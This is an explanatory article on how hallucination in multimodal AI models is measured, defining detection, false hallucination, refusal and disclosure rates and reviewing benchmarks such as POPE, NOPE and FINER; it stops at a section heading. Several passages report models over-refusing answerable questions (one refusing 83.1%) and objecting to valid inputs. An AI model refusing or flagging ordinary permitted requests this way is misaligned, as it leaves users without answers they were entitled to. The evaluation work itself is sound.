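# Metrics for hallucination detection in multimodal models: detection, false hallucination, logical-violation, refusal and disclosure rates

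## What counts as a hit, a miss and a false report in a hallucination test?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in images, audio or video as well as text. A user can give it a photograph and ask what is on the table, or a chest X-ray and ask whether the lungs look healthy, and most such models answer in ordinary prose. Sometimes the answer includes something the input does not support, such as a fork on an empty table. Researchers call this hallucination. A hallucinated statement reads just like an accurate one, so researchers need a test to find out how often models hallucinate.

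Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) counts any inconsistency with the input or with established world knowledge, so a model that mistakes a photograph of the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids has hallucinated. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for text-only models, argues against this definition. It compares the output only with the model's input and training data, and treats errors about the world as a separate problem of factuality. In one of its examples, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. The input is the easier standard to score against, since the examiner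 has it.

Marking free descriptions is slow and open to dispute, because someone has to decide whether the picture supports each phrase. Many tests instead use fixed questions with known answers. POPE, an early example, uses only questions about whether a named object is in the picture. A judge then sorts each reply into one of a few classes. The judge can be a person, another model, or a simple rule that looks for "yes" or "no".

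The target is whatever the test asks the model to find, such as an object, a false premise in the question, a contradiction in the input, or an unsupported statement in another model's answer. A positive case is a test case in which the target is present, and a negative case is one in which it is absent. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A VLM-based Method for Visual Anomaly Detection in Robotic Scientific Laboratories*, tested whether two vision-language models (models that take images and text) could spot faults in a chemistry laboratory. The target was a fault in the procedure, such as a missing container, so the 500 pictures of abnormal states were the positive cases and the 501 pictures of normal states were the negative cases. Each case consists of the picture together with the question, because the same picture can be normal at one stage of the work and abnormal at another.

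### Two jobs under the name "hallucination detection"

In much of the literature, "hallucination detection" refers to a detector, a method that checks a model's answer for statements that the input does not support. Detecting these statements is a different job from reading a picture well. Chen and colleagues separate benchmarks from detection methods, and anyone who compares percentages across papers has to do the same.

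*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) gives a clear example of how a detector is tested, though with text only. The researchers took 400 real conversations between people and chatbots, each with two exchanges, and annotators marked 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%) as containing a hallucination. The researchers then gave language models the question and the answer and asked whether the answer contained a hallucination. The 251 marked answers are the positive cases, and a hit means that the detector flagged one of them. The 31.4% is the hallucination rate of the chatbots that wrote the answers, but for the detector it is only the share of test cases that are positive.

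*ZINA Multimodal Fine grained Hallucination Detection and Editing* (2026) extends the same task to multimodal models and makes it more fine-grained. The detector has to mark the exact words that are wrong, assign each error to one of six types, and propose a correction. Hits are still easy to count, but there is no obvious way to count negative cases because correct text doesn't divide naturally into separate units. Any false alarm rate will therefore depend on how the examiner divides the paragraph.

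Some detectors give a score instead of a yes or no. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), a paper on large vision-language models (LVLMs), uses the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate as one of its measures. This is the share of unsupported items that the detector catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 5% of the supported items. A high rate means that the detector works well, but the model it checks may still hallucinate often. Some papers use "true positive rate" for a model that answers questions about pictures, in which case a high value means that the model finds what is there.

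The two jobs overlap in the judge, because a judge that reads free-form replies and labels them is in effect a detector. In *HALP* (2026), the language model GPT-4 labels the replies. It compares each reply with a reference answer and flags it only if it mentions things that are not in the image, contradicts the reference, or is completely incorrect. Accurate paraphrases pass. The paper describes this strategy as lenient. A stricter rule could produce a higher hallucination count from the same replies.

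### Six cells and five rates

With two kinds of case and two kinds of answer, a results table would need four cells. Models also decline to answer, so it needs a third column. The figures here are invented, for a test of 1,000 questions:

| | Model reports the target | Model denies the target | Model refuses to answer | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive cases** (target present) | 150 (hits) | 30 (misses) | 20 | 200 |
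| **Negative cases** (target absent) | 80 (false reports) | 680 (correct denials) | 40 | 800 |

Some researchers do not give refusals their own column. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025), a paper on text models, puts refusals and hallucinations under one label because it aims to elicit a correct answer where one exists. That is reasonable for this purpose, and a search for phrases such as "don't know" and "cannot" found few refusals in the data. Even that count was slightly too high, because some replies containing those phrases were not refusals. But in the table above, merging the two categories would turn the top row into 150 successes and 50 failures. A reader could no longer tell a model that denies what is in its input from one that keeps declining to answer, and the two problems need different fixes.

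Five rates come out of tests of this kind:

- **Detection rate:** positive cases in which the model reports the target, divided by all positive cases. Here 150 of 200, or 75%.
- **False hallucination rate:** negative cases in which the model reports the target, divided by all negative cases. Here 80 of 800, or 10%.
- **Logical-violation detection rate:** the detection rate when the target is a contradiction or impossibility in the input. Here 75% again, if all 200 positive cases are of that sort.
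- **Refusal rate:** cases in which the model declines to give the requested answer, divided by all cases of a stated kind. Here 60 of 1,000 (6%) overall, 20 of 200 (10%) among positive cases and 40 of 800 (5%) among negative cases.
- **Disclosure rate:** cases in which the model states a relevant limit or failure, such as a missing or unreadable image, divided by the cases in which that limit or failure exists. The six cells supply neither number. (A different measure of the same name counts leaks of personal data, and there a lower value is better.)

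The name "false hallucination rate" is clumsy because "false" describes the report, not the hallucination. Statisticians call the same fraction the false positive rate.

Refusals stay in the denominators of the first two rates. Of the 200 positive cases, the model reports 75%, denies 15% and refuses 10%. Any refusal of a positive case makes the "not detected" rate, here 25%, higher than the "denied" rate. Excluding the refusals would raise the detection rate from 75% to 83% (150 of 180).

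### The same rate under other names

These five names do not all come from one paper. Chen and colleagues' table of the field's common metrics contains none of them, although it includes the first of the fractions under its old name, recall. Lin and colleagues report the complement of recall, the share of abnormal pictures that a model classes as normal, as a "missed detection rate". They turn every reply into a binary decision, so the two rates add up to 100% in their test, but they would not in the table above.

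In *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) measure an "error detection rate". They planted errors in mathematics questions that come with pictures, and posed each faulty question once plainly and once with an added instruction to check the premises. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, flagged 4.7% of the errors in the plain version (the "spontaneous" error detection rate) and 55.1% in the version with the instruction (the "guided" rate). All 4,200 inputs contain an error, so the test cannot measure false reports, and a model that objected to every question would score 100%.

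*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) supplies that lower half with 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes. Each pair has one scene whose outcome is plain to see and one in which a single change makes the outcome impossible to determine, because a wall hides the collision, the film stops too early, or the question itself has no answer. The model should abstain on the second scene. The target is the missing evidence, and the model reports it by abstaining, so the "reports" and "refuses" columns become one. The paper's "abstention recall" is therefore a detection rate. Its "false abstention" has the form of a false hallucination rate, although "over-refusal" would be a more natural name, since the model declines a question it could have answered. When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of the unanswerable cases and 1.5% of the answerable ones,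 and GPT-5 Pro on 18% and 0.7%.

Tests that score refusals and reports separately need a rule for replies that do both, such as "I can't say, because the wall blocks the view", which declines to answer but also identifies the problem. Counting these replies as reports seems sensible, because the user has learned what is wrong. Counting them as refusals gives a lower detection rate for the same behaviour.

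"False acceptance rate" is even harder to classify. Bang and colleagues use it for the share of questions about nonexistent things, such as an invented bookshop in Hong Kong, that the model answers as if the thing were real. If the target is the false premise, these questions are positive cases and an acceptance is a miss, but if the target is the bookshop, they are negative cases and an acceptance is a false report. The percentage is the same either way but belongs in a different row of the table, so a writer has to state which target is meant. One sentence in the paper mistakenly computes the rate from the cases in which the model does *not* treat the invented thing as real, though the results only make sense under the opposite definition, in which a lower rate is better.

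The loosest term of all is "hallucination rate". It can mean any of these:

| Measure | What goes on top | What it is divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate in Ren and colleagues | Answers that contain a hallucination | All answers |
| Hallucination rate "when not refused" in Bang and colleagues | Wrong or unverifiable answers | Questions that the model did not refuse |
| CHAIR per object, an early measure for image captions, as Chen and colleagues give it | Invented objects | All objects that the caption mentions |
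| CHAIR per sentence, from the same source | Sentences with an invented object | All sentences |

None of the four divides by the number of negative cases, so none of them is the false hallucination rate. In the invented test above, for example, the 80 false reports are 10% of the negative cases but 35% of everything the model reported.

A single paper can measure hallucination in several ways. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines three hallucination rates and a graded score. One rate uses a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. The other two first split the answer into small claims, one with conventional language-processing tools and the other with GPT-based judges. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) uses AMBER, a benchmark with 1,004 picture-description items. AMBER has two error measures, a CHAIR score for invented objects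 and "Hal", which also includes wrong attributes and relations. It pairs them with "Cover", the share of the objects in the picture that the description mentions. Cover is a detection rate in which each object is a case. It is needed because a description that names only one obvious object will do very well on both error measures but badly on Cover.

The choice of denominator can change how models compare, as Bang and colleagues' results on short, answerable factual questions show. Among the questions each model did not refuse, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, hallucinated on 48.4% and GPT-4o on 45.2%. But Llama refused 83.1% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4.1%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers come to about 8% for Llama and 43% for GPT-4o, which makes Llama look five times safer. However, Llama answered only 8.7% of the questions correctly, against 52.6% for GPT-4o.

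## What does the detection rate measure?

The detection rate is the share of all positive cases, including refused ones, in which the model reports the target. In the invented test above, the rate is 150 / 200 = 75%.

Both numbers come from the top row of the table, so the rate would be 75% whether the model got all 800 negative cases right or all of them wrong. Because the detection rate measures only missed targets, a model that always reported the target would score 100%.

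A model's detection rate also varies with the prompt and the errors being tested. The same model can flag 5% or 55% of the same errors depending on what the prompt asks for, and it usually flags a larger share when the errors are easy to spot.

### The same errors with and without a request to check

The 2025 study by Yang and colleagues shows the effect of the prompt most clearly. They sampled problems from MathVision and MathVista, two collections of mathematics problems with pictures. GPT-4o rewrote the text of each sampled problem to contain one error and left the picture unchanged. Human reviewers then checked the results until they had 300 questions for each of seven types of error. The study used a plain and a guided version of each of these 2,100 questions, for a total of 4,200 inputs.

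Two of the study's three measures are detection rates. The spontaneous rate is for the plain questions, and the guided rate is for questions that include the instruction to check. The third measure records whether a model's answers lean towards the picture or the text. The examples below are the ones the researchers gave GPT-4o to imitate, and the figures are percentages.

| Type of error | Example | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, told to check | Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to check |
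|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear reference | Someone removes one of two groups of balls, but the question does not say which | 3.3 | 55.3 | 23.7 | 66.0 |
| Wording error | A car travels "for 60 m and 2 hours" | 1.0 | 56.3 | 13.7 | 50.3 |
| Misused term | A square has a radius of 10 cm | 4.3 | 64.0 | 21.0 | 61.7 |
| Irrelevant or incorrect condition | A question about the cost of pencils adds the price of pens and the shop's address | 0.0 | 39.0 | 14.3 | 69.0 |
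| Missing condition | The question asks for a rectangle's area but gives only the ratio of its sides | 4.3 | 48.0 | 16.7 | 45.7 |
| Conflicting conditions | A garden is 12 m long and also 14 m long | 3.3 | 39.0 | 13.3 | 27.7 |
| Faulty reasoning | The question subtracts the width of a surrounding path where it should add it | 16.7 | 84.3 | 51.0 | 83.7 |
| **Average** | | **4.7** | **55.1** | **22.0** | **57.7** |

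Gemini's 22.0% was the best spontaneous result among the ten models. Spontaneous detection is a poor predictor of detection with an instruction to check, and vice versa. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 8.4% on the plain questions, ahead of GPT-4o, but its 39.1% with the instruction was 16 points behind. The gap with the instruction was even wider between two open models of the same size, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and aya-vision-32b. Both flagged just under 6% of the errors in the plain questions, but with the instruction Qwen flagged 19.3% and aya 48.6%.

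Some misses are not obviously failures. The pencil question has a correct answer, and a model that ignores the pens and answers correctly has done what most people would want. That response still counts as a miss, so GPT-4o's 0% detection rate on that type of question is probably less alarming than it looks.

The two detection rates also use slightly different marking rules. OpenAI's o3 model judged the replies, with manual checks afterwards. For the plain questions, it was instructed to check whether the reply mentioned a conflict and described it clearly and logically. For the guided questions, it was instructed to check only whether the reply acknowledged the conflict. The easier rule may explain some of the gap, but at 50 points the gap is probably too wide for the rule to explain most of it.

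### Why the instruction raises the rate

The study's lack of error-free questions is a more serious problem. Without them, the data cannot show whether the instruction made GPT-4o better at finding errors or just more likely to object to anything.

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) included sound questions in a similar experiment with small text-only models. The test used 120 questions that rest on a false assumption and 120 that do not, all written by Reddit users. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B challenged none of the 240. When Wagner added an instruction to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of the faulty questions, but also 57% of the sound ones. With the same instruction, Qwen2.5-7B's detection rate rose from 0% to 76%, but it also challenged 78% of the sound questions, so there was no sign that it could tell the two kinds apart. Larger multimodal models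 may do better, but a guided detection rate alone can't show that they do.

Evidence also supports a more encouraging explanation, that models often identify an error but leave it out of the answer. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 study by the same research group, tested five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In their reasoning, the models identified an average of 47% of the planted errors, but their final answers mentioned only 28%. The figures were 51% and 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 42% and 16% for GLM-4.6V, an open model. An instruction to check could recover some of these lost reports by making it clear that the user wants to hear about errors. This is a guess, because none of the prompts in this experiment asked for a check.

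Rewording a prompt seems to have very little effect on the detection rate if the new wording doesn't ask for a check. Li and colleagues rewrote their prompts in a formal style and a terse one, neither of which hinted at errors, and tested them on three models with 300 inputs. The detection rate never changed by more than 2.7 percentage points.

The detection rate can also fall when a question takes the false premise for granted. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), models answered 97.4% of plain questions about visible objects correctly, so they could recognise what was in the pictures. Accuracy fell to 72.8% on questions that tested for a similar-looking object that was absent, and to 43.5% when the question presupposed that the absent object was there. If a test is meant to measure detection of false premises, it will give a much higher rate when it asks about the object directly than when it presupposes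 it in a question about something else.

### Which rate a user should look at

The spontaneous rate applies to people who don't suspect an error. A student who photographs a worksheet and asks for the answer to question 4 has no reason to also ask whether the question makes sense. If the worksheet contains an error like those in the 2025 study, GPT-4o would mention it less than 5% of the time.

The guided rate applies when a teacher asks the model to check the worksheet before printing it. GPT-4o would then catch a little over half of the errors, and the rest would be printed. The teacher would also have to deal with any false alarms, and the study doesn't show how many to expect.

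A company could close the gap by adding the instruction to every conversation, but the student would then get the false alarms along with the guided rate. Without the instruction, quoting the guided rate for a product aimed at unsuspecting users overstates its performance, by a factor of almost twelve for GPT-4o.

### Results on newer models

Spontaneous detection is still poor in newer models, although it has improved. The full benchmark of Li and colleagues contains 3,146 flawed inputs from nine subjects, including chemistry, medicine and finance, and never asks for a check. To count as a hit, a reply must say explicitly that something is wrong with the input. A model that silently corrects the error and carries on has missed it. The 14 models, most of them from 2025, averaged 33.2%:

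| Model | Spontaneous detection rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking) | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 16.0 |

The Qwen3-VL models had the highest detection rates by a wide margin, and even the smallest one tested, with 8 billion parameters, reached 53.3%. But they also objected to about one in five valid inputs, so part of their lead may come from a general tendency to object.

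*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including the 2026 models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in conversations of ten questions about one picture. The first three questions describe an object correctly, and the other seven repeat the same error, such as calling a train a bus. With 1,080 pictures, each model faces 7,560 wrong descriptions, which are the positive cases. On average, models corrected about 56% of errors about what the object was, 41% of those about its attributes, such as colour, and 15% of those about its location. They wrongly "corrected" only about 1% of the accurate descriptions, so they were not objecting indiscriminately.

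Ma and colleagues don't treat every uncorrected error as a failure, and I think readers shouldn't either. One of their questions refers to "the bus on the tracks" in a picture of a train, and GPT-5.4 replied that it appeared to be at a station platform. The model may have mistaken the train for a bus, or it may have worked out what the user meant and answered helpfully. The detection rate is the same in both cases because it counts what the model reports. Some models also made fewer corrections when the wrong description was repeated, but a person who had already pointed out the mistake might not bring it up six more times either.

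### A rate holds only for the mix of targets tested

GPT-5.2's 28.2% looks like a sixfold improvement on GPT-4o's 4.7%, but the two figures come from tests with different errors in them.

Suppose the 200 positive cases in the invented test were 100 large objects, of which the model detected 95, and 100 small ones, of which it detected 55. This gives the same 75% as before. With the same detection rate for each size, the model would score 87% on a test with 160 large objects and 40 small ones, and 63% on a test with 40 large and 160 small.

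Four types of input in the newer benchmark have conspicuous faults: a missing picture, a missing instruction, a picture that belongs to a different subject, or a question with no knowable answer. GPT-5.2 flagged about half of these inputs. These four types make up 1,195 of the 3,146 cases but account for roughly two-thirds of its correct detections. Without them, its detection rate would be about 15%. It flagged 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but only 3.5% of the contradictions between two pictures, so choosing different cases could produce almost any overall rate. GPT-5.2 is probably better than GPT-4o at detection, but the two averages exaggerate the difference.

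The 2025 study has the same problem on a smaller scale. Faulty reasoning accounts for one-seventh of the plain questions but 110 of Claude Sonnet 4's 177 hits, and without that type Claude's spontaneous rate would drop from 8.4% to 3.7%. The mix of question types can even reverse a comparison. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4o flagged 3.3% of the errors that conflict with the picture and 6.7% of those that do not, but the second group includes all the faulty-reasoning questions. Without them, the 6.7% becomes 1.7%, and conflicts with the picture appear easier to catch rather than harder.

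In these studies, the types of error differ in many ways besides difficulty. Min, Kim and colleagues varied the difficulty on purpose in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*. They tested 29 models on their 2026 benchmark, MIOH, which has 3,484 multiple-choice questions about sets of pictures. The questions cover whether an object is present, how many there are, what attributes it has and where it is. A typical question asks whether any of the pictures shows a surfboard.

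Besides a set of easy questions, MIOH has three harder sets. In the "hard positives" the object is present but small, partly hidden, or otherwise difficult to recognise. In the "hard negatives" it is absent from a scene where one would expect it, such as a kitchen without a frying pan. The last set raises the number of pictures to eight. These are the percentages of correct answers to the questions about whether an object is present:

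| | Easy | Hard positives | Hard negatives | Eight pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 62.4 | 51.5 | 51.9 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.4 | 78.4 | 88.6 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0 | 80.7 | 81.5 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.3 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 30.7 |

These are accuracies rather than detection rates, because a model can also err by choosing another object from the list. Accuracy on the hard positives comes closest to a detection rate. It is 13 points lower than on the easy questions for GPT-5 and about 2 points lower for Gemini. GPT-5 is clearly ahead of Gemini on easy objects but slightly behind on difficult ones. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, beats Gemini on the easy questions but gets barely half of Gemini's score with eight pictures. The three models therefore rank differently on easy cases than on harder ones.

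Having more chances to make a mistake explains only part of the drop with eight pictures. Min and colleagues asked about each picture in the same sets separately and combined the answers. Every model they compared did better this way than when it saw all the pictures at once. The difficulty of a target therefore depends partly on what is shown with it, and a detection rate measured on single photographs may be too optimistic for someone who uploads a whole album.

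Harder cases don't always produce a lower score. On the counting questions, the models averaged 24.3% on the easy set and 27.0% on the hard positives. Min and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, since the models were already close to guessing on the easy questions and couldn't score much lower.

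## What does the false hallucination rate measure?

The false hallucination rate is the share of all negative cases in which the model reports the target. The denominator includes cases the model refused. A lower rate is better, and in the invented test it is 80 / 800 = 10%.

The calculation uses only the bottom row of the table, so the rate would still be 10% if the model had missed all 200 targets that were present. A model that never reports anything scores a perfect 0%, and so does one that refuses every question, because a refusal doesn't count as a false report. Excluding the 40 refusals here would raise the rate only slightly, to 10.5% (80 of 760). But if a model refused half of the negative cases, its rate would be half its rate on the negative cases it answered.

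### The same reply can be a false report or a miss

Suppose a picture shows a table with a plate and a knife but no fork. The question is "What colour is the fork's handle?", and the model replies that it is silver.

As with the questions about the invented bookshop, the class of this reply depends on the target. It is a false report if the target is the fork, and a miss if the target is the false premise in the question. With a fork in the picture, everything flips:

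| Picture | Model's reply | If the target is the fork | If the target is a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fork | The handle is silver | False report | Miss |
| No fork | There is no fork | Correct denial | Hit |
| Fork | The handle is silver | Hit | Correct denial |
| Fork | There is no fork | Miss | False report |

The same replies produce different rates depending on the target. Suppose that all 1,000 questions in the invented test take an object for granted, as the fork question does. If the target is the object, the detection rate is 75% and the false hallucination rate is 10%. If the target is the false premise, the 800 pictures without the object become the positive cases. The model said the object was absent in 680 of them, so its detection rate is 85%. It also said the object was absent in 30 of the 200 pictures with it, so its false hallucination rate is 15%.

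Both pairs of figures are correct, but a reader who compares the 75% from one paper with the 85% from another will wrongly conclude that the models differ. One way to identify which target a paper uses is to calculate the score of a model that accepts whatever the question assumes. That model has a false hallucination rate of 100% if the target is the object, and a detection rate of 0% if the target is the false premise.

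### POPE and the choice of absent objects

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced POPE in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* because they found the older CHAIR measure unstable. When they asked LLaVA, an early open model, for "a brief description" of a picture instead of "a short caption", invented objects rose from 10.5% to 18.8% of those it mentioned. CHAIR also needs complicated rules to pick out the objects from free text.

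POPE replaces the caption with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The main version uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Each photograph comes with six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three ways of choosing the absent objects:

- **Random:** any objects that are not in the picture.
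- **Popular:** the objects that appear most often in the whole collection but not in this picture.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear together with the ones in the picture, such as a keyboard when there is a mouse.

The popular and adversarial versions are based on which objects models tend to invent in captions. Across four models, roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most common in MSCOCO. For pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

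The paper reports recall (the detection rate) and the percentage of "yes" answers, but not the false hallucination rate. It is easy to recover, though. Half of the questions are positive cases, so the percentage of "yes" answers is the average of the detection rate and the false hallucination rate. For InstructBLIP on the adversarial questions, the false hallucination rate is therefore 2 × 68.97 − 93.33, or about 45%. The same calculation gives these percentages for all five models:

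| Model | Detection rate | False hallucination rate, random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 93–94 | 16 | 31 | 45 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 82–83 | 27 | 46 | 50 |
| LLaVA | 100 | 91 | 95 | 98 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 99–100 | 93 | 98 | 98 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Judged by detection rate alone, MultiModal-GPT is the best of the five. It found every object because it said "yes" to practically everything.

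This tendency to give one answer regardless of the input is called response bias, and the percentage of "yes" answers is a quick check for it. A model that answers everything correctly says "yes" to exactly half of the questions. LLaVA said "yes" to 95% to 99% of them, so it almost certainly has a response bias. Less extreme percentages are harder to interpret. InstructBLIP's rose from 55% on the random questions to 69% on the adversarial ones, but its detection rate hardly changed. The rise probably happened because the absent objects were more plausible, rather than because the model had become more inclined to say "yes" in general.

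POPE's main score is F1, which combines recall with precision. On a balanced test, a model that always says "yes" has an F1 of 66.7, so a score of 68 is only slightly better than that. This also weakens the paper's evidence that POPE is stable when the questions are reworded. Li, Du and colleagues asked LLaVA the questions in four different wordings, and its F1 stayed between 66.67 and 68.65. But LLaVA said "yes" to nearly everything, which keeps F1 close to 66.7 whatever the wording. InstructBLIP, which gave both answers, would have been a better model for the experiment.

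A more convincing check compares InstructBLIP's yes-or-no answers with its captions. None of the 1,303 objects it answered "no" about appeared in its captions, and it answered "yes" about all 664 test objects that did. Even when answers and captions agree like this, they can give very different hallucination rates. Only about 2.6% of the objects in InstructBLIP's captions were invented, while it accepted 45% of the absent objects in the adversarial questions. The two rates have different denominators, and the captions averaged only about eight words, which left few chances to invent anything. A false hallucination rate from yes-or-no questions measures how readily a model accepts an absent object named in the question, and it is a poor guide to how often the model will mention one unprompted.

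POPE has become too easy for many newer models. In *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that its absent objects are no longer misleading enough because POPE chooses them from general statistics and ignores what a particular picture looks like. One of their alternatives picks absent objects that resemble those in the picture. For InternVL3-8B, a small open model, precision fell from 83.7% with POPE's adversarial method to 80.1% with this alternative, while recall stayed at 80.6%. Their design uses equal numbers of present and absent objects, so these figures imply a rise in the false hallucination rate from about 16% to 20%. For LLaVA-NeXT-8B, it rose from about 17% to 24%.

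### NOPE and questions that take the object for granted

*Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Lovenia, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tested for false reports with open questions, such as "Where is the spoon in the picture?" when there is no spoon and the right answer is "nowhere". It found that only about 0.4% of the questions in existing collections had an answer of this kind, so ordinary accuracy scores barely measured false reports.

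More questions came from ChatGPT, which listed objects that would suit a picture but weren't in its caption, then reworded a template question about each one. This produced about 29,500 questions. Three people checked a sample of 150 and judged about 92% of them valid. In an earlier method, ChatGPT wrote each question in one step, and only about half were valid.

All ten models did badly on the test questions whose answer was "none" or similar. The best, GIT, matched the expected answer exactly 9.5% of the time, and scored 17.9% under a looser rule that accepted any word from a short list including "none", "nothing", "nobody" and "zero". Models that did better on ordinary questions did not always do better on these. PromptCap answered 32.7% of the ordinary questions correctly, twice as many as ALBEF, but gave an accepted negative answer only 1.7% of the time, compared with 8.2% for ALBEF.

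GIT's score of 17.9% means that its false hallucination rate is at most about 82%. The true rate could be well below that, because a correct reply such as "There is no spoon in the picture" scores zero under all of the measures used, as Lovenia and colleagues acknowledge. POPE mostly avoids this problem because a simple rule can recognise "yes" and "no", but its yes-or-no questions are less like the ones people ask.

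### FINER and detailed questions

A person who wants to know about a picture will often describe part of it in the question, and any detail of the description can be wrong. Xiao, Kim and colleagues, in *FINER* (2026), studied how this affects false reports. They wrote seven versions of a question about each picture, all of them containing exactly one error, and allowed the model to answer only "yes" or "no". The right answer was always "no". For a picture of a white cat on a blue and white chair, the versions were roughly these:

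| Level | What the question gets wrong | What it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It asks about a wolf | Nothing |
| 2 | The cat has a brown coat | Cat |
| 3 | Its head is tilted backward | Cat, coat |
| 4 | Its ears are drooping | Cat, coat, head |
| 5 | It is sitting below the chair | Cat, coat, head, ears, chair |
| 6 | It is sitting on a sofa | Cat, coat, head, ears, sitting on something |
| 7 | The chair is purple and orange | Cat, coat, head, ears, sitting on a chair |

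On 320 samples from one collection, the accuracy of InternVL3.5-14B fell from about 80% at level 1 to about 20% at levels 5 to 7. The correct answer is always "no" and the only wrong answer is "yes", so its false hallucination rate rose from about 20% to about 80%. On 1,687 samples from a second collection, the rate rose from about 42% to about 85%. The same model is 89.5% accurate on POPE, so a good POPE score evidently doesn't mean a model will do well on questions this detailed.

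The reason for the rise isn't clear, because several things change from one level to the next. The questions get longer, a larger part of each one is true, and the errors change from a whole animal to the colour of a chair. The model may also answer "yes" more often to long questions. Xiao and colleagues recognise that mixing objects, attributes and relations makes the cause hard to isolate, and their main benchmark separates the three.

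The main benchmark also adds positive cases. Each question with an error has a partner without one, and both have five possible answers. The model has to say whether the description is right and, if it isn't, choose the correct version. It gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly. A model that accepts everything scores 0%, and so does one that rejects everything, while guessing gives 4%. These are the percentages of pairs that two of the models got right on the collection with 320 samples in the earlier experiment:

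| | Several objects | Several attributes | Several relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 74.5 | 68.1 | 47.0 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 58.2 |

These scores set an upper limit on the false hallucination rate, because a model fails a pair whenever it makes a false report. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 77.8% of the relation pairs right, so it accepted at most 22.2% of the false relations. The actual figure is probably lower, since models also fail pairs for other reasons, such as rejecting a true description or choosing the wrong correction.

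The "what" questions are the hardest. One of them asks what is walking on a shiny blue rock, when the rock in the picture is uneven and grey. InternVL3.5-14B answered that it was a bear. Its mistake was accepting the description of the rock, not naming the animal. The answer is a miss if the target to detect is the false premise, but a false report if the target is a blue rock, even though the model never said the rock was blue.

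### Pressure in the prompt

The wording of a request can also raise the rate. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, made 800 artificial pictures in which the target is missing or unreadable. The pictures include name badges with blurred text, clocks whose time can't be read, and scenes that suggest an absent object, such as a speaker at a podium without a microphone.

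Nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) answered five versions of the question about each picture. For a badge, the mildest version is a question about whether the name is clearly visible, and the harshest is an order to provide the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

The study measures hallucination in two ways. The first uses a set of rules to check whether each reply asserts something unsupported, such as a name, a time or the presence of the object. The hallucination rate is the percentage of replies that do, and it is a false hallucination rate because all the cases are negative. The second uses GPT-4o-mini to grade the severity of each reply, without the picture, from 1 (a refusal or a denial) to 5 (an elaborate invention). "Maybe it says John" gets a 3, and "JORDAN written in white capital letters" gets a 5. The severity score adds information that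 a simple count leaves out, because a user is more likely to question the hesitant guess.

The false hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 23.1% with the mildest wording to 41.8% with the harshest, and its average severity rose from 2.39 to 2.85. DeepSeek-VL-7B's rate rose from 38.6% to 63.8%. InternVL2.5-8B's rate stayed between 14.1% and 14.6% at every level, while Gemma-4-E4B-IT's rose from 1.5% to 13.5% at the middle level and then fell to 0.1% at the harshest.

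The overall averages are less reliable, because the figures in the paper's table and text differ. The table puts InternVL2.5-8B at 14.4% and DeepSeek-VL-7B at 52.2%, while the text gives 3.4% and 61.8%. The severity scores don't settle which figures are right. InternVL2.5-8B's average severity is 1.13, so at most about 6.5% of its replies can score 3 or more, the study's threshold for a hallucination. If the 14.4% is right, the rules and GPT-4o-mini must give different results for more than half of the replies that the rules flagged.

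The five versions also differ in more than tone. For a badge, the mildest version asks whether the name is visible, while the others ask for the name itself. A model can avoid a false report on the mildest version just by answering "no". For the missing objects, the two strongest versions tell the model to answer "present" when it is uncertain. A model that follows this instruction will make more false reports, but it should also find more hard-to-see objects. The study can't show whether the models did so, because none of its pictures contain the target.

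### How a threshold moves both rates

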